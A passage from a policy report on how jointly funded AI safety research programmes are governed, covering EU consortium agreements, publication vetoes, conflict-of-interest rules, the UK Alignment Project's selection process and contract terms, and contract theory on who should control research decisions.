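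The European Commission's model agreement lets the funder review the work as well as the accounts, if necessary with outside experts, to check that the partners carried it out properly. A recipient may object to an expert on grounds of commercial confidentiality or conflict of interest, but the agreement does not make the objection binding. Reviewers could well notice that a promised study is missing. However, they judge the work against the approved plan, so they would have little to find if the partners had removed the study from the plan by a valid procedure.

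Suppose an AI company in a consortium tells the others that it will not provide its newest model for a test of safeguards. The team tests an older, open model instead, and the assembly approves the change.

- A financial auditor finds that the staff worked the hours they claimed, and passes the accounts.
- A project reviewer finds that the team delivered the study in the revised plan.
- A decision auditor asks who proposed the change, what the company had told the others and whether it voted.

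The first two can both reach a correct and favourable conclusion without detecting influence over the agenda. In-kind support makes that influence even harder to detect. A company that joins as an associated partner claims no costs under the EU grant, so no auditor certifies what it contributed, even if its model was the only contribution the project could not replace.

Two duties in the European text produce some records that a decision audit can use. Recipients must notify the funder of conflicts of interest, and must immediately tell the funder and one another about changes in ownership. If an AI company bought a small institute mid-project, the other partners would learn of it. But these duties apply only once recipients have a grant. A rejected proposal has no grant agreement, periodic reports or invoices, so any requirement to record the reasons for rejection has to come from the funder's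 own rules.

### Publication: comment, delay and refusal

Most consortium clauses give partners a right to object to publication on stated grounds. This falls between a right to comment, which lets a partner suggest changes to a draft but leaves the decision to the authors, and a right to refuse, which lets a partner block publication. The strength of a right to object depends on what happens when the authors and the objecting partner cannot agree.

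The European Commission's model sets default rules, which the partners may change. DESCA lengthens the periods and adds a limit on delay. Its procedure applies during the project and for one year afterwards.

| | EU model grant agreement | DESCA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before publication | 15 days | 45 days |
| Time to object | 15 days from notice | 30 days from notice |
| Grounds | Significant harm to legitimate interests in results or background | The same, plus harm to the protection of results or background, and the objector's confidential information |
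| Longest delay | None stated | 90 days from the objection, on a condition |
| Another partner's unpublished material | No separate approval rule in the publication procedure | Needs the owner's written approval |

Under DESCA, a company that waits until day 30 to object can request a delay until day 120. A paper planned for day 45 would then appear 75 days late. For a paper about a commercial AI model, four months may be long enough for the company to replace the model and dismiss the findings as out of date.

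The 90-day limit also does not guarantee publication. After 90 days, DESCA permits publication only if the authors have addressed the objections, and it does not specify who decides whether they have. The objector must state precisely what it wants changed and may not unreasonably persist once the authors have taken suitable measures, but a company and a university can disagree in good faith about what is suitable. The duty of confidentiality continues after the 90 days in any case. A charter could name an outside person to rule on such disputes within, say, two weeks, and permit publication if that person does not rule in time.

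The right to refuse is in a separate clause. No partner may publish another's unpublished results or background without the owner's written approval, and the owner needs no reason to withhold it. For example, a university team might test how often a company's model evades a safeguard. The team owns the measurements because it generated them, so the company can only object to their publication. But if the paper also describes an unpublished training method that the company brought to the project, the company can block that passage. Many safety papers would contain both kinds of material, and readers may not be able to interpret the measurements without the method. The partners should agree at the start that measurements of a model's behaviour are the testers' results, and list the technical details a paper may always include, such as the model's version and the test settings.

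The funder has a weaker right than the partners. Recipients must inform it before any communication they expect to have a major media impact, but that clause does not let the funder block the communication. The funder may also publish its own summaries of non-sensitive material, so a state funder can present a finding in its own words.

The grant rules for data differ slightly from those for papers. Recipients must make their research data public unless doing so would harm their legitimate interests, including commercial ones, or conflict with other constraints. If they withhold data, they must justify it in the project's data management plan. The rules rarely require written reasons for decisions, but a charter could also require them for delayed papers and abandoned studies.

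### Conflict rules, from disclosure to a ban

Disclosure is the mildest tool for handling conflicts of interest, and the US Public Health Service, whose agencies include the National Institutes of Health, builds its regulation on financial conflicts around it. Researchers report significant financial interests to their own institution. The institution decides whether an interest could directly and significantly affect the design, conduct or reporting of the funded research, and if so it must manage the conflict and report it to the funding agency. The institution is close to the facts, but it also wants to keep the grant, and the regulation covers the researchers' finances but not the institution's own.

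EU rules require grant recipients to notify the funder of a conflict of interest, financial or otherwise, and to correct the situation immediately. The funder may check their measures, require further measures by a deadline, and reduce or end the grant if they breach this duty. A programme that requires only disclosure relies on readers to discount what a conflicted person says, and experiments can test whether readers do so correctly.

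GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, asks staff and affiliates with moderate or strong conflicts of interest to recuse themselves. Those with strong conflicts must also refrain from giving opinions or other input that could plausibly bias the decision. The second rule matters because someone who leaves before the vote may already have persuaded the others. GovAI does not define "moderate" and "strong" in its published policy or name the person who assigns these grades. A charter that borrows the rule should do both.

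The policy is undated, and some of it is probably old, because it describes GovAI's sponsorship by the charity Effective Ventures as temporary and calls GovAI's main funder by its former name, Open Philanthropy. The wording of its recusal rule is still a useful model, but the policy is weak evidence of who holds which post at GovAI today. When it was written, the chair of the advisory board also had a senior job at Google DeepMind, an AI company, and GovAI acknowledged that such dual roles need care.

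Separate committees go further by dividing the work in advance so that nobody evaluates what they chose or paid for. Bans are stricter still. ERA-LEARN excludes possible applicants from running a call, and GovAI refuses donations from for-profit organisations. With a ban, nobody has to judge whether a particular donor or reviewer is biased, but the programme loses money and expertise. An AI safety fund that barred everyone with ties to a major developer would have few reviewers who had worked on the largest models. A narrower ban may be enough. For example, a funder's employees could answer factual questions in writing but not score any proposal that concerns their employer or its competitors.

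### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, a Boston non-profit that funds research on air pollution, is structured to keep its research separate from its sponsors. The US Environmental Protection Agency and motor vehicle makers jointly provide its core funding. The agency regulates the manufacturers, so each side would have reason to distrust a study the other had commissioned.

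A board of directors that is independent of the sponsors governs the institute. A Research Committee of outside scientists develops the calls for proposals, selects studies and follows their progress. When a study ends, a separate Review Committee examines the final report. Its members had no part in selecting or supervising the study, so they have no earlier decisions to defend. They write a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which the institute publishes with the report. The institute publishes results whether or not they suit a sponsor, and it does not recommend policies.

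This design protects results from sponsors' influence better than it protects the research agenda. The institute consults its sponsors when it plans its research, and either could stop paying. An industry might also benefit whatever the research finds, if a regulator waits for the next study before acting. This is the main criticism of such joint funding, and having separate committees does not resolve it.

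The reply is persuasive as long as the sponsors' interests are opposed. A topic that both the regulator and the manufacturers consider worth studying is unlikely to serve only one of them, and a sponsor that helped plan the research will find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result. The regulator can also still act on the evidence it already has.

In AI safety, government and industry funders may not have opposing interests. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country could share their wish to avoid certain questions, and joint funding would then let both press to leave those questions out. Much research on air pollution also uses air monitors and health records that car makers do not control, whereas studying an unreleased AI model requires the developer's cooperation. A programme that copied the two committees would still have to secure access to the models before its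 first call for proposals.

### A decision record, field by field

In the following invented record, a government and two AI companies pay for a fund. Proposal 27 would test whether the safeguards on a model from Company X, one of the funders, hold up during long tasks. Reviewer B works for Company X. Reviewers score proposals from 1 to 10, and the panel considers those that average at least 7.

| Field | Entry | What an outsider can check |
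|---|---|---|
| Dates | Received 3 February; first four reviews complete 20 February; Reviewer E's review 3 March; decision 10 March | Whether the panel kept to its timetable |
| Question | Whether to fund 18 months of tests on Company X's model | Whether the panel judged the proposal as submitted |
| Decision-makers | Chair and five members, with employers | Who had power over the outcome |
| Interests | B declared employment at Company X on 21 February, after scoring | Whether the declaration came in time |
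| Action | Chair removed B's review and appointed Reviewer E; two members had already read it | Whether the conflicted view reached the panel |
| Scores | A 8, C 7, D 8, E 7; B's removed score was 4 | Whether the conflict could have changed the result |
| Other input | Letter from Company X on the cost of model access | Whether a funder influenced the panel by another route |
| Options rejected | A cheaper test on an open-weight model | What the programme chose not to learn |
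| Decision | Fund, by five votes to one | Whether the vote met the threshold |
| Reasons and dissent | No funded project covers the question; one member thought the budget too high | Whether the reasons match the published criteria |
| Conditions | Company X supplies a named version for 18 months and gives written reasons if it ends access | Who is responsible if the study stops |
| Release and storage | Public summary in 30 days; full record to an independent auditor; kept for ten years | Who can examine the decision later |

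The record must keep the review that the chair removed. With B's score of 4, the first four scores average 6.75, and the proposal would have fallen below the line. With E's score instead, the average is 7.5. If the record listed only the final scores, readers would not see that one employee of a funder could have stopped the study.

The chair removed the score after B had read the proposal, so an employee of Company X still knows how the applicants intend to test its model. The fund should first send reviewers only the title, a two-line summary and the applicants' names, and release the full text once the reviewers have declared their interests.

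Rejected proposals need the same form, because influence over the agenda would show in which proposals were turned down. A fund with hundreds of applications cannot complete the full form for each one. It could record the scores, declared interests and a one-sentence reason for every proposal, and use the full form only where a funder had an interest or the panel departed from the ranking.

Panel members may reasonably object that they will speak less freely if outsiders can read their reasons, and applicants may not want rivals to see unfunded ideas. Publishing only a summary and giving the full record to an auditor largely addresses both concerns. The auditor then needs to be as independent of the funders as the reviewers are, with a budget that no funder can cut in response to a finding.

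## What AI safety funding programmes publish about their governance

The Alignment Project has published several parts of its charter online, including guidance for applicants, cost rules and one funder's standard contract. These documents cover the application process from first draft to grant, and the powers the British government has over a project it funds. They contain much less about how the funders deal with one another.

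### One application form, many funders

The project began with over £15 million, and the partners that joined in February 2026 brought another £12 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's £5.6 million is therefore about a fifth of the £27 million total and nearly half of the new money. The UK AI Security Institute lists 16 backers on the project's website:

- six public bodies and research institutes: the institute itself, its Canadian and Australian counterparts, CIFAR, UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)
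- four companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services
- six philanthropic and investment funders: Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy

Amazon's support is at least partly in kind. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) put it at £5 million in cloud credits. The published totals do not separate cash from credits, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the £27 million researchers could spend on salaries.

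Although the Alignment Project calls itself a fund, its backers seem to share an application form and a review rather than pay into a single account. UK AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that the grant agreement is between "the funder(s)" and the organisation that hosts the research. Only certain funders accept applications from companies, and a company may receive venture capital in exchange for shares instead of a grant. The recommended length is four to six months for research the institute funds directly, and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general.

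In a consortium under DESCA, a company can veto a study that threatens its legitimate interests. When backers share only an application form, a company can refuse to fund a study, but another backer can still fund it. Public money is then the main protection for topics that companies would rather avoid. That protection may be weaker for long studies, because the institute recommended that its own projects last no more than six months.

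### Who sets the agenda

The project funds work on how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and on how to design systems that do not attempt them. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides these questions by academic discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical.

Official descriptions differ on who is in charge of this agenda. The UK government described the project as "led by" its expert advisory board. UK AISI wrote on the project's website that the advisers "will guide the direction and research focus", but named itself as the leader in its answers to applicants. The advisers have a decision right only if they lead, because guidance can be ignored. Published terms of reference for the advisers would settle which role they have.

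UK AISI describes some priority areas in far more detail than others. It explained that much of the difference reflects what "we or our collaborators have focused on to date", asked readers not to take it as a ranking, and promised to fill in the thinner areas. However, a researcher can more easily write a convincing proposal on a problem that the funder has already broken into parts, so past interests can shape the applications without anyone intending it.

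The institute refers applicants to lists of further ideas by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Anthropic is a backer, and the other two have people among the advisers. This gives them some influence over the research agenda, but it is mild because the institute offers the lists only as examples and accepts proposals on other topics. The institute could easily add lists from organisations with no tie to the fund, or from critics of the companies.

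The criteria may also favour research that helps companies over research that scrutinises them. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, proposals should consider how the research "aligns with industry or regulatory needs" for developing or deploying AI safely. A tool that helps companies monitor their models easily meets this test. A study of whether companies keep their safety commitments could also meet it, since regulators would want to know, but applicants would also have to show that the study fits a programme about technical risks from misaligned systems. The institute welcomes non-technical proposals that fit its priorities.

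### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The first round had five steps:

1. Applicants submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget.
2. The institute checked who was eligible. Its "research sponsors", who are researchers assigned to help applicants, then judged the eligible submissions on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity.
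3. Each shortlisted team worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks on a full proposal.
4. An assessment panel that excluded the sponsors reviewed the full proposals and made recommendations.
5. A body called the Selection Board Panel decided which projects to fund.

The institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants to projects in eight countries.

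UK AISI kept the sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias", since someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal will probably want it to win. This safeguard is sound, but it applies only to the second stage, which rejected far fewer applications than the first. About one application in eight passed the first stage, and about six in ten of those received funding. The institute's staff and eligibility checks removed some 700 proposals that, under the published procedure, the independent panel would not have seen.

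The planned timetable left little time for the first stage, which made the larger cut. UK AISI's *How to apply* gives 10 September 2025 as the deadline and 17 September as the date for first-stage results. Staff could read early submissions from 30 July, but 800 applications of the maximum length would come to nearly a million words. The institute may have taken longer than planned, since it had meant to notify winners in November and the public announcement came in February.

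Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback, which is understandable given how many there were. But if the first stage removed every proposal on a sensitive topic, applicants could not discover this by comparing reasons for rejection. The institute could reduce this risk by having the independent panel read a random sample of the rejected applications. A 5% sample would be only about 35 proposals, a third as many as the panel already reviewed.

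It is also unclear how many bodies took part in the final stage. The answers to applicants mention the Selection Board Panel in one place and, in another, a "review committee" that makes the final decision. The February announcement credits expert reviewers and a "moderation board". These may all be names for one or two groups, but a charter should use one name for each body so that people can check whether the right body made a decision.

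### Extra scoring by the funders

UK AISI told applicants that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". The guidance does not specify whether these scores count towards the common ranking or only help a funder choose which approved projects to support.

The second use can shift the agenda even if a company blocks nothing and every project it supports has passed independent review. In an invented example, the panel approves 70 projects and unrestricted money covers 50 of them. A company offers to pay for ten of the remaining 20, which it picks by its own criteria. The company has then chosen a sixth of the 60 funded projects, and the ten left unfunded may include the ones it liked least. An outsider could detect this only by seeing the list of 20 and the company's criteria.

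OpenAI stated that its grant did not influence the existing selection process. But that process already allowed funders to score applications, so the statement would be accurate whether OpenAI picked projects from the approved pool or had no say. Nothing in the announcements suggests that it picked any. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant, which may have limited the company's involvement in the awards. OpenAI could make a clearer commitment by agreeing to fund the next projects in the panel's ranking without seeing the list first.

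### Computing power and model access

Funded teams can receive cloud credits and model API credits. Teams can also request dedicated hardware if their work needs it for security. The institute assembles each package case by case. In August 2025, it told applicants that it would explain how it allocates Amazon's credits "in due course".

Credits of this kind let a team run a model but do not by themselves let it inspect the model's internal workings. The published guidance does not commit any company to supply a particular model or to keep it available until a study ends. A team whose experiments depend on one model would have to negotiate such a commitment separately.

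UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* allows teams to spend grant money on licences for software, data and cloud computing. This probably covers fees for model access, in which case a team could buy access as an ordinary customer instead of asking a backer to provide it. The model's provider could still refuse under its terms of service.

### The government's contract

Recipients of UK AISI funding sign a contract with its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which can be downloaded from UK AISI's *DSIT-AISI Grant Funding Agreement* page. The terms are not negotiable. Recipients had one week to review and sign them according to the website, but two according to the application guidance.

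The contract from DSIT gives the department most of the power to change a project:

| Matter | The department's rights | The recipient's position |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and amount | May change either by reasonable written notice | May not change the funded work |
| Performance measures | May redefine them after a review | May comment during the review |
| Money from other sources for the same work | May refuse it at its sole discretion | Must report it before accepting it |
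| Audit | May audit for up to seven years after the agreement ends | Must keep spending records for seven years |
| Early exit | May leave on 30 working days' notice | Has the same right |

DESCA requires the partners to vote on changes to the work plan, whereas here one funder can change it by letter, and the recipient's main protection is that it can leave. A minister could therefore drop a line of research without persuading the panel that selected it.

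The department and the university have the same right to end the contract, but the university stands to lose more if either does. The contract's standard text gave three months' notice, but the covering letter shortens this to 30 working days, about six weeks. A university that has hired a researcher for the project may have to keep paying the salary after the contract ends, because the department accepts no liability for the cost of ending anyone's employment. The department also pays monthly in arrears, so the university is usually waiting to be reimbursed for money it has already spent.

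The department's power to refuse other funding could protect a study or harm it. The department could stop a team from taking money from a company whose model the team is testing. It could also refuse a foundation's offer to extend a study that had become politically awkward. Requiring the department to give written reasons would help an auditor distinguish refusals that protect a study from those that harm it.

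#### Publication and use of results

The institute told applicants that publication limits would depend on the funding source and the type of project, so applicants could not know the limits until they knew who would fund their project. It also said that projects backed by venture capital might face extra restrictions.

The department's own contract places fairly few limits on publication. It does not require the department to approve papers, and it lets recipients charge the cost of publishing and publicising results to a research grant. Its definition of confidential information covers anything the parties develop during the work, but recipients must keep secret only what belongs to the department. Since recipients own the results, they should be free to publish most findings. This is less clear if a research sponsor helps to design a test, because part of the method might then belong to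 the government.

A larger risk comes from a clause that lets the department suspend, reduce or reclaim a grant if an employee of the recipient "brings the Authority into disrepute". The clause has no exception for honest research, although applying it to an accurate paper that embarrassed the government would strain its wording. The department must give recipients a chance to remedy any default it considers remediable, but disputes about withholding money are outside the contract's first stage of dispute resolution. The department could exclude research findings from the clause by adding one sentence.

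The department also receives a permanent, royalty-free licence to use the results to support other projects. It may sublicense them, so it could pass a new safety method to any AI company, including one that backs the fund. This is probably an advantage for a programme that wants its methods adopted, but a serious drawback for researchers who hope to sell exclusive rights to an invention. UK AISI said the licence goes to "the Alignment Project", but the contract names the department, so a recipient paid by another backer would need to check who gets it.

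#### Conflicts, records and other funders' terms

Under the British terms, recipients must avoid activities that conflict with their obligations and must have procedures for managing bias and conflicts of interest. Unlike the European model agreement, the clause on conflicts does not itself require them to report a conflict to the funder. It also binds only recipients, so it does not cover reviewers, advisers or other backers.

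The duty to keep records lasts longer than the European one but covers only spending and income, so the records support an audit of finances but not of decisions. The cost guidance requires a "full audit trail" for staff time, but this means proof of hours worked.

DSIT warns that other funders' agreements may contain different terms. ARIA (2024) publishes a standard grant agreement that includes a schedule of royalty percentages, which DSIT's contract lacks. It isn't clear whether ARIA uses this agreement for Alignment Project grants, but two public funders in the same coalition evidently have different commercial terms available. A programme with many funders could set minimum terms for all of them, especially on publication, and let each add its own rules on payment.

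The department's contract also appears to be an unfinished draft. Many cross-references point to a "paragraph 0" that does not exist, and a drafter asks in a comment beside the default clause whether the text needs changing. Recipients may have signed a corrected version, so until the department publishes one, the online text is good but imperfect evidence of the terms that bind them.

### Advisers with ties to AI companies

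The project lists seven advisers. Most hold university posts, but Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. In February 2026 the UK government called Levine a research scientist, but on the project's website UK AISI lists her as a visiting research scientist, with "TBC" (to be confirmed) beside her name. The difference matters for a conflict-of-interest rule because a visitor and a permanent employee may have different financial interests in the company.

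Google DeepMind is not a listed backer, so Levine's position there does not give a funder a second way to influence the project. But the company builds the kind of systems the project studies, and could benefit if the agenda favoured methods it already used. The same concern applies less strongly to Redwood, which has its own research programme.

There is a good case for including company researchers. Companies hold much of the practical knowledge about the largest models, and researchers following an agenda written without it could end up working on problems that developers have already solved. Company researchers can also say when a proposed method would be too slow or expensive to use. Advisers from several organisations can correct one another, and the project's academics come from fields as different as cryptography and psychology.

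The published descriptions give the advisers a role in direction and do not mention a vote on grants. This separation limits their influence on individual awards but not on the agenda. Recusal from the selection panel would come too late to limit their influence on the agenda, so a rule that applies before the call opens would be more useful. Under such a rule, an adviser from a company could explain what its models can do and comment in writing on draft topics, while people without company ties decide whether to include research that would examine those models.

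A list of advisers' main jobs also has limited value as a declaration of interests, because it would not show company board seats, shares, consulting income or research funding. A short public register with dated entries would let outsiders compare an adviser's interests with the decisions made in the same month.

### Comparison with other funds

The selection procedure probably comes from the institute's earlier grant schemes. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offered up to £200,000 per project. The fund has the same two stages and the same research sponsors who help applicants refine their proposals. The Alignment Project's cost guidance even bases one restriction on projects lasting only four to six months, although the coalition recommended up to 24 months.

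That history would explain why the documents cover the relationship between funder and researcher thoroughly but relations among funders only briefly. A government scheme that spends its own money doesn't need rules for sharing decisions with companies, such as how to count a company's vote. It does need them once companies join, and the documents lack them.

The AI Safety Fund is associated with the Frontier Model Forum, an organisation of companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at over $10 million and reports that the new grantees were chosen from over 100 proposals "through a rigorous review process". The projects include SecureBio's tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm, and research at the University of Illinois on the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers.

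Those projects concern serious risks, and their methods could produce results that the Forum's members would dislike. But the members also make the systems that such tests examine, so describing the selection process as "rigorous" is not enough explanation. Outsiders can check the Alignment Project's process against its stages and criteria. Both programmes name the winning projects, which helps readers judge what they fund but doesn't show which topics they turned down.

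### The seven decisions in the Alignment Project

| Decision | Body that holds it | Whether the text is public |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | The institute, with guidance from the advisers | The priorities are public; the advisers' role appears only in brief and differing descriptions |
| Call text | The institute issues it; the other funders' role in approving it is unclear | The call is public, but it does not explain who approved it |
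| Selection | Research sponsors shortlist, an independent panel recommends and the Selection Board Panel decides; funders may add scores | The stages and common criteria are public; the guidance omits the board's members and the funders' own criteria |
| Access to models and data | The project team assembles each package from what the backers supply | The offer is public; the guidance has no rules for allocating credits or keeping a model available |
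| Changes in mid-project | The department, for projects it funds | The department's contract is public; other funders may use different terms |
| Publication | The recipient, under the department's contract; otherwise it depends on the funder | The department's terms are public; for other projects the guidance promises only case-by-case rules |
| Termination | The department or the recipient, under the department's contract; the guidance names no body that decides whether to hold another round | The department's exit terms are public |

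The issue in the last row has already had practical consequences. The second round promised for summer 2026 is now unlikely, but the page on research priorities still advertises it. The UK AI Security Institute expects to run other academic grant programmes, but it did not explain there who made the decision or whether the co-funders agreed, which a researcher who had prepared a proposal for the summer would want to know.

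The guidance, the answers to applicants, the department's contract and the project's web pages also omit the agreement among the funders. They do not show whether any company has a vote on the Selection Board Panel or record who withdrew from a decision because of a conflict of interest.

### When the documents are silent

A rule may exist even if these documents omit it. The institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, so it presumably had a procedure that the applicants' documents do not describe. An unpublished agreement could also bar every company from the selection board. Applicants have little use for such a clause, so its absence from a guide written for them is only weak evidence that it does not exist.

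The absence of a rule from a document is more informative when the rule would affect the document's readers. Applicants need to know whether a funder can delay their paper, and the institute answered that this would depend on the funder. That suggests the coalition had no common publication rule in August 2025, though it may have adopted one later.

Outsiders cannot rely on unpublished rules, even good ones, because they cannot check them. Some details can reasonably be kept private. Reviewers may face pressure if their names are known during a round, and a contract with a company may contain information about its security. The institute could publish the reviewers' names after the round closes and release the funders' agreement with the sensitive passages removed.

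The department is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and its contract with recipients states that it may have to disclose information about them. A researcher could ask it for the agreement among the funders, the board's membership, the declarations of interest and any extra scoring criteria. The department might refuse parts of the request on grounds such as commercial confidentiality, but it would have to identify the exemption. The AI companies and private foundations in the coalition have no equivalent duty, so a researcher might not be able to obtain a scoring sheet this way if a company had kept it to itself.

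## Economic theory of shared control over research

Even a fully published charter would leave some decisions open, because nobody can list in advance everything that may happen in a research project. Suppose a charter gives a team 18 months' access to a named model from an AI company. After six months the team finds an odd behaviour and wants to check whether the company's newer model shows it too. The charter does not mention the newer model, so the company decides whether to give the team access.

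No contract can anticipate every relevant event. Economists therefore call contracts incomplete, and they call the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open residual control. Allocating this control is a powerful tool for creating incentives, according to UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016). In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart argued that residual control has a best allocation, sometimes with one owner and sometimes split between several. The usual reasoning is that partners invest less in a project if someone else can later decide how to use the product. For ordinary private goods, the theory therefore implies that the partner whose investment matters most should have control.

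Safety findings are closer to a public good, since many people can use them at once. Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, concluded that control over such a good should go to the party that values its benefits more, even if another party is the main investor. If a company supplies scarce computing power to a programme and a public agency values the findings most, the agency would hold residual control.

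The evidence is mixed for Besley and Ghatak's rule that the party who values a public good most should own it. *Optimal ownership of public goods in the presence of transaction costs* (Müller and Schmitz, 2017) showed that if the parties must spend money to start negotiating, government ownership can be best even when a non-governmental partner values the good more. In a laboratory experiment with 480 participants, Kusterer and Schmitz found support for the older theory of private goods, but their results cast some doubt on the rule for public goods.

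According to VoxEU, Hart moved away from the theory of residual control because of a deeper objection from the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. They argued, roughly, that parties who cannot describe future events may still foresee what those events would be worth to them, and could agree on a procedure that makes each side reveal this later. But such procedures are intricate, and DESCA and ERA-LEARN's template assign votes and vetoes instead.

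### Formal and real authority

The partner with the right to decide may not determine the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. If a board approves whatever its best-informed member proposes, the board has formal authority but that member has real authority.

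Their model has a principal and an agent, who can stand for a funder and a researcher. They face several projects that look identical at the start, and at least one is so bad that neither would choose a project without knowing more. Each can make an effort to learn what the projects are worth. The funder succeeds with probability E and the researcher with probability e.

The funder's favourite project is worth B to the funder, and the researcher's favourite is worth b to the researcher. The researcher's favourite gives the funder a fraction α of B on average, and the funder's favourite gives the researcher a fraction β of b. If the funder has formal authority, the payoffs are:

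- Funder: EB + (1 − E)eαB − the funder's cost of learning
- Researcher: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − the researcher's cost of learning

If the funder is informed, it chooses the project it prefers. If only the researcher is informed, the funder accepts the researcher's proposal, because a second-best project is better than none. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

In a simple case, b is 1 and effort e costs the researcher e²/2. The marginal benefit of effort is then 1 − E and its marginal cost is e, so the researcher chooses e = 1 − E. If the funder raises E from 0.2 to 0.6, the researcher's effort falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

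| Funder's monitoring (E) | Researcher's effort (e) | Funder chooses | Researcher's proposal goes ahead | No project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 16% | 24% |

Closer monitoring gives the funder its favourite project more often but also raises the chance that no project goes ahead. If α is above about 0.83, the higher level of monitoring leaves the funder worse off even if it costs nothing. A funder that shares most of a team's goals should therefore avoid checking every question the team chooses.

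The funder could instead give the researcher formal authority. The researcher's effort in the simple case is then 1 − βE, because the funder's favourite goes ahead only if the researcher has nothing to propose. With β at 0.5 and E at 0.6, effort is 0.7 instead of 0.4. However, the funder loses control over the choice when both are informed.

Aghion and Tirole also describe intermediate arrangements that a charter could borrow. The researcher could start work without approval while the funder keeps the right to stop it. Because using that right is costly, the funder would do so only if the mismatch was serious. Alternatively, the funder could delegate the choice to someone whose goals lie between its own and the researcher's, such as a programme director from outside both organisations.

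These results concern the search for good projects and do not apply where everyone knows in advance what misconduct looks like, as with embezzlement or tax fraud. Aghion and Tirole point out that closer checking improves behaviour in such cases. A safety programme could therefore check strictly whether partners supply the access they promised and report all their results, but interfere less in researchers' choice of questions.

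### When one partner holds the model or the data

Suppose the research concerns an AI model that only one company can inspect. The other partners may control the vote on the research plan, but it is so hard for them to find out what the model can do, or which experiments are feasible, that they are very unlikely to learn it. They will then accept almost anything the company proposes. The company can therefore shape the agenda without a veto, even if it has only one vote in nine or none at all. The same applies to data that only one partner holds.

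The company may also have reason to keep the other partners uninformed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains from a better-informed superior only if β, the share of its best payoff that it would get from the superior's favourite project, is greater than e, its own effort. If the company's effort is 0.8, it would volunteer information only if the other partners' favourite project gave it more than 80% of what its own favourite would. Voluntary disclosure is therefore least likely when the partners' interests differ most. A charter should specify from the start what the company must disclose, instead of relying on its goodwill during the project.

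The uninformed partners still have some power if they can verify what the company shows them. Aghion and Tirole note that a principal can withhold approval until the agent provides information that rules out a harmful project. For example, a consortium could refuse to approve a company's test plan until the company shows it the earlier test results on which the plan is based.

The partners need an enforceable promise of access to the AI model, or a copy held by someone outside the company, because knowledge alone would not stop the company from switching the model off.

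The model counts only the payoffs of the two parties, which is a serious limitation for safety research. If a company and a government both prefer studies that avoid an awkward question, α and β are high and the theory predicts little conflict, even though the public may lose the study it needed most. Aghion and Tirole also assume in their basic model that money does not affect the researcher's choices, which is doubtful if the researcher hopes for a job or another grant from the company.

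### When researchers should choose their own questions

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) asks when a line of research should move from universities to companies. In the model, the line must pass through several stages, and only success at the last yields a product, worth V. At each stage, a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative that does not advance the line. A scientist prefers the practical strategy with probability q.

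A university lets scientists choose and pays them a wage of R. A company makes them follow the practical strategy. Scientists who dislike it want extra pay of z, but nobody knows their preferences when they are hired, so the company adds (1 − q)z to every wage. With one scientist at the last stage, the expected payoffs are:

- Company: pV − R − (1 − q)z
- University: qpV − R

In the final stage of a research project, a company does better than a university if pV is greater than z. Here p is the probability that the stage succeeds, V is the value of the finished product, and z is the extra pay a scientist requires to work on an assigned project they would not have chosen. At an earlier stage, the value of reaching the next stage replaces V. That value is lower because more can still go wrong, so the case for academic freedom is stronger early on.

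Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with a drug worth $10 billion that needs ten successful stages. If the chance that all the later stages succeed is one in a thousand, success at the first stage is worth only about $10 million. Saving $100,000 a year on each scientist may then justify letting some of them pursue other research. At the last stage, the saving is trivial compared with the value of keeping everyone on the task.

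Moving a line of research from a university to a company too early can also reduce its chance of success. In an eight-stage example, the probability of success is 7.8% if the first three stages take place at a university, but only 4.4% if the research moves to a company after the first stage. The company hires fewer scientists because they cost more there. The example favours universities because it assumes that their scientists cost nothing.

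In a further version, the alternative strategy sometimes leads to new lines of research. A company would neglect any that were too far from a product to justify the wages it pays, but university scientists would pursue some of them.

For AI safety, the theory supports giving researchers freedom on basic problems, such as how to interpret the inner workings of neural networks. It is less reliable for late-stage work, because V measures only what a product earns. Testing whether a released AI model evades its safeguards may benefit the public but harm the company, which would then assign its scientists to other work. Such a test still needs someone to direct it, and under Besley and Ghatak's rule that should be someone who values the finding.

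In the economic model, the practical strategy is also equally likely to succeed at the university and at the company. But if only the company's staff can use its best AI model, a university team may be much less likely to succeed, even if it can choose its strategy freely. University researchers therefore need a right of access to the AI model as well as academic freedom.

### The right to terminate

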